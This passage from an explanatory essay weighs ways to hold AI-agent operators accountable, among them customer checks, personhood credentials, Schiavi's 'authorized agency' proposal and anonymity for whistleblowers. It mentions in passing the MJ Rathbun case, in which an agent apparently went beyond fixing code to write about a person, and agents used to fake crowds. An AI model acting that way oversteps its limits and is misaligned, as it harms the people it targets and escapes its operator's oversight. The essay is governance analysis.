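Banks have to check who their customers are, and governments could ask the same of companies that sell access to models or rent out computing power. South and colleagues mention proposals to check the customers of computing providers. Such checks would give investigators a name when an operator used a commercial model or a rented server. Honest customers would lose some privacy, and the checks would miss operators who run small models on their own computers, even though a model that runs on a laptop can already be quite persuasive.

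Checks on account sellers are harder to enforce, because selling fake accounts usually already breaks a platform's rules. It is probably more practical for platforms to check the phone numbers and payment cards that the sellers depend on.

Personhood credentials would let someone prove that they are a real person without revealing which one. If a platform allowed one account per credential, an operator who wanted 1,000 accounts would need 1,000 people. Paying each of them €20 would add €20,000 to the cost of a campaign like IntelEye's. South and colleagues propose combining the credentials with delegation, so that an agent could enter a human-only space if it represented a verified person.

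A credential that keeps its owner anonymous can't identify an operator, but it can make fake crowds harder to create. It wouldn't stop real residents who agreed to post the agent's complaints under their own names, or a fake newspaper that needs only one account.

### Authorized agency

Adam Schiavi, an anaesthesiologist and bioethicist at Johns Hopkins, proposed "authorized agency" after the MJ Rathbun attack, in Undark's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem* (2026). It has four parts:

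- An authority envelope sets out what the agent may do, to whom, with what data, and when it must stop or ask.
- A human-of-record is a publicly named person who approved these limits and answers for the agent even if it exceeds them.
- Interrupt authority gives that person an absolute right to pause or disable the agent.
- An answerability chain lets others trace an action back to the person who authorised it.

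Schiavi prefers this to legal personhood for AI, which he thinks would let people blame the agent for what they had started. His proposal suits the MJ Rathbun case because the operator apparently meant no harm. A proper envelope would have let the agent fix code and report on its fixes, but made it ask before writing about a person. The operator's name would also have been on the result, which might have encouraged them to read it.

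The essay doesn't explain how to make a dishonest operator name anyone. The ferry firm could ignore the idea or appoint the student who had already registered the agent. Tech Policy Press' *The Internet Was Built for Human Agency* warns of a similar outcome, in which actions can still technically be attributed but no one is accountable because the chain of responsibility has become opaque.

### The engineer who exists

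Suppose a real ship's engineer on one of the ferries sees the crew ignore a fire alarm. She opens an anonymous account to warn passengers and has an AI agent write and post for her, so that her employer can't recognise her writing. A rule that ties every agent to a named person might expose her, or frighten her into keeping quiet.

Chan and colleagues take this objection seriously, noting that less anonymity can endanger people, discourage whistleblowing and make people less willing to express new ideas. If data leaked, criminals could also use an agent's activity records to choose valuable targets, or steal its ID and act in its name. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that identity binding may not suit every use of agents.

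A narrower rule might require identity checks only for people who buy ads or run large numbers of accounts. The engineer needs one account and no advertising, so she would stay anonymous. Whoever runs the ferry page would too, as long as the page grew without ads.
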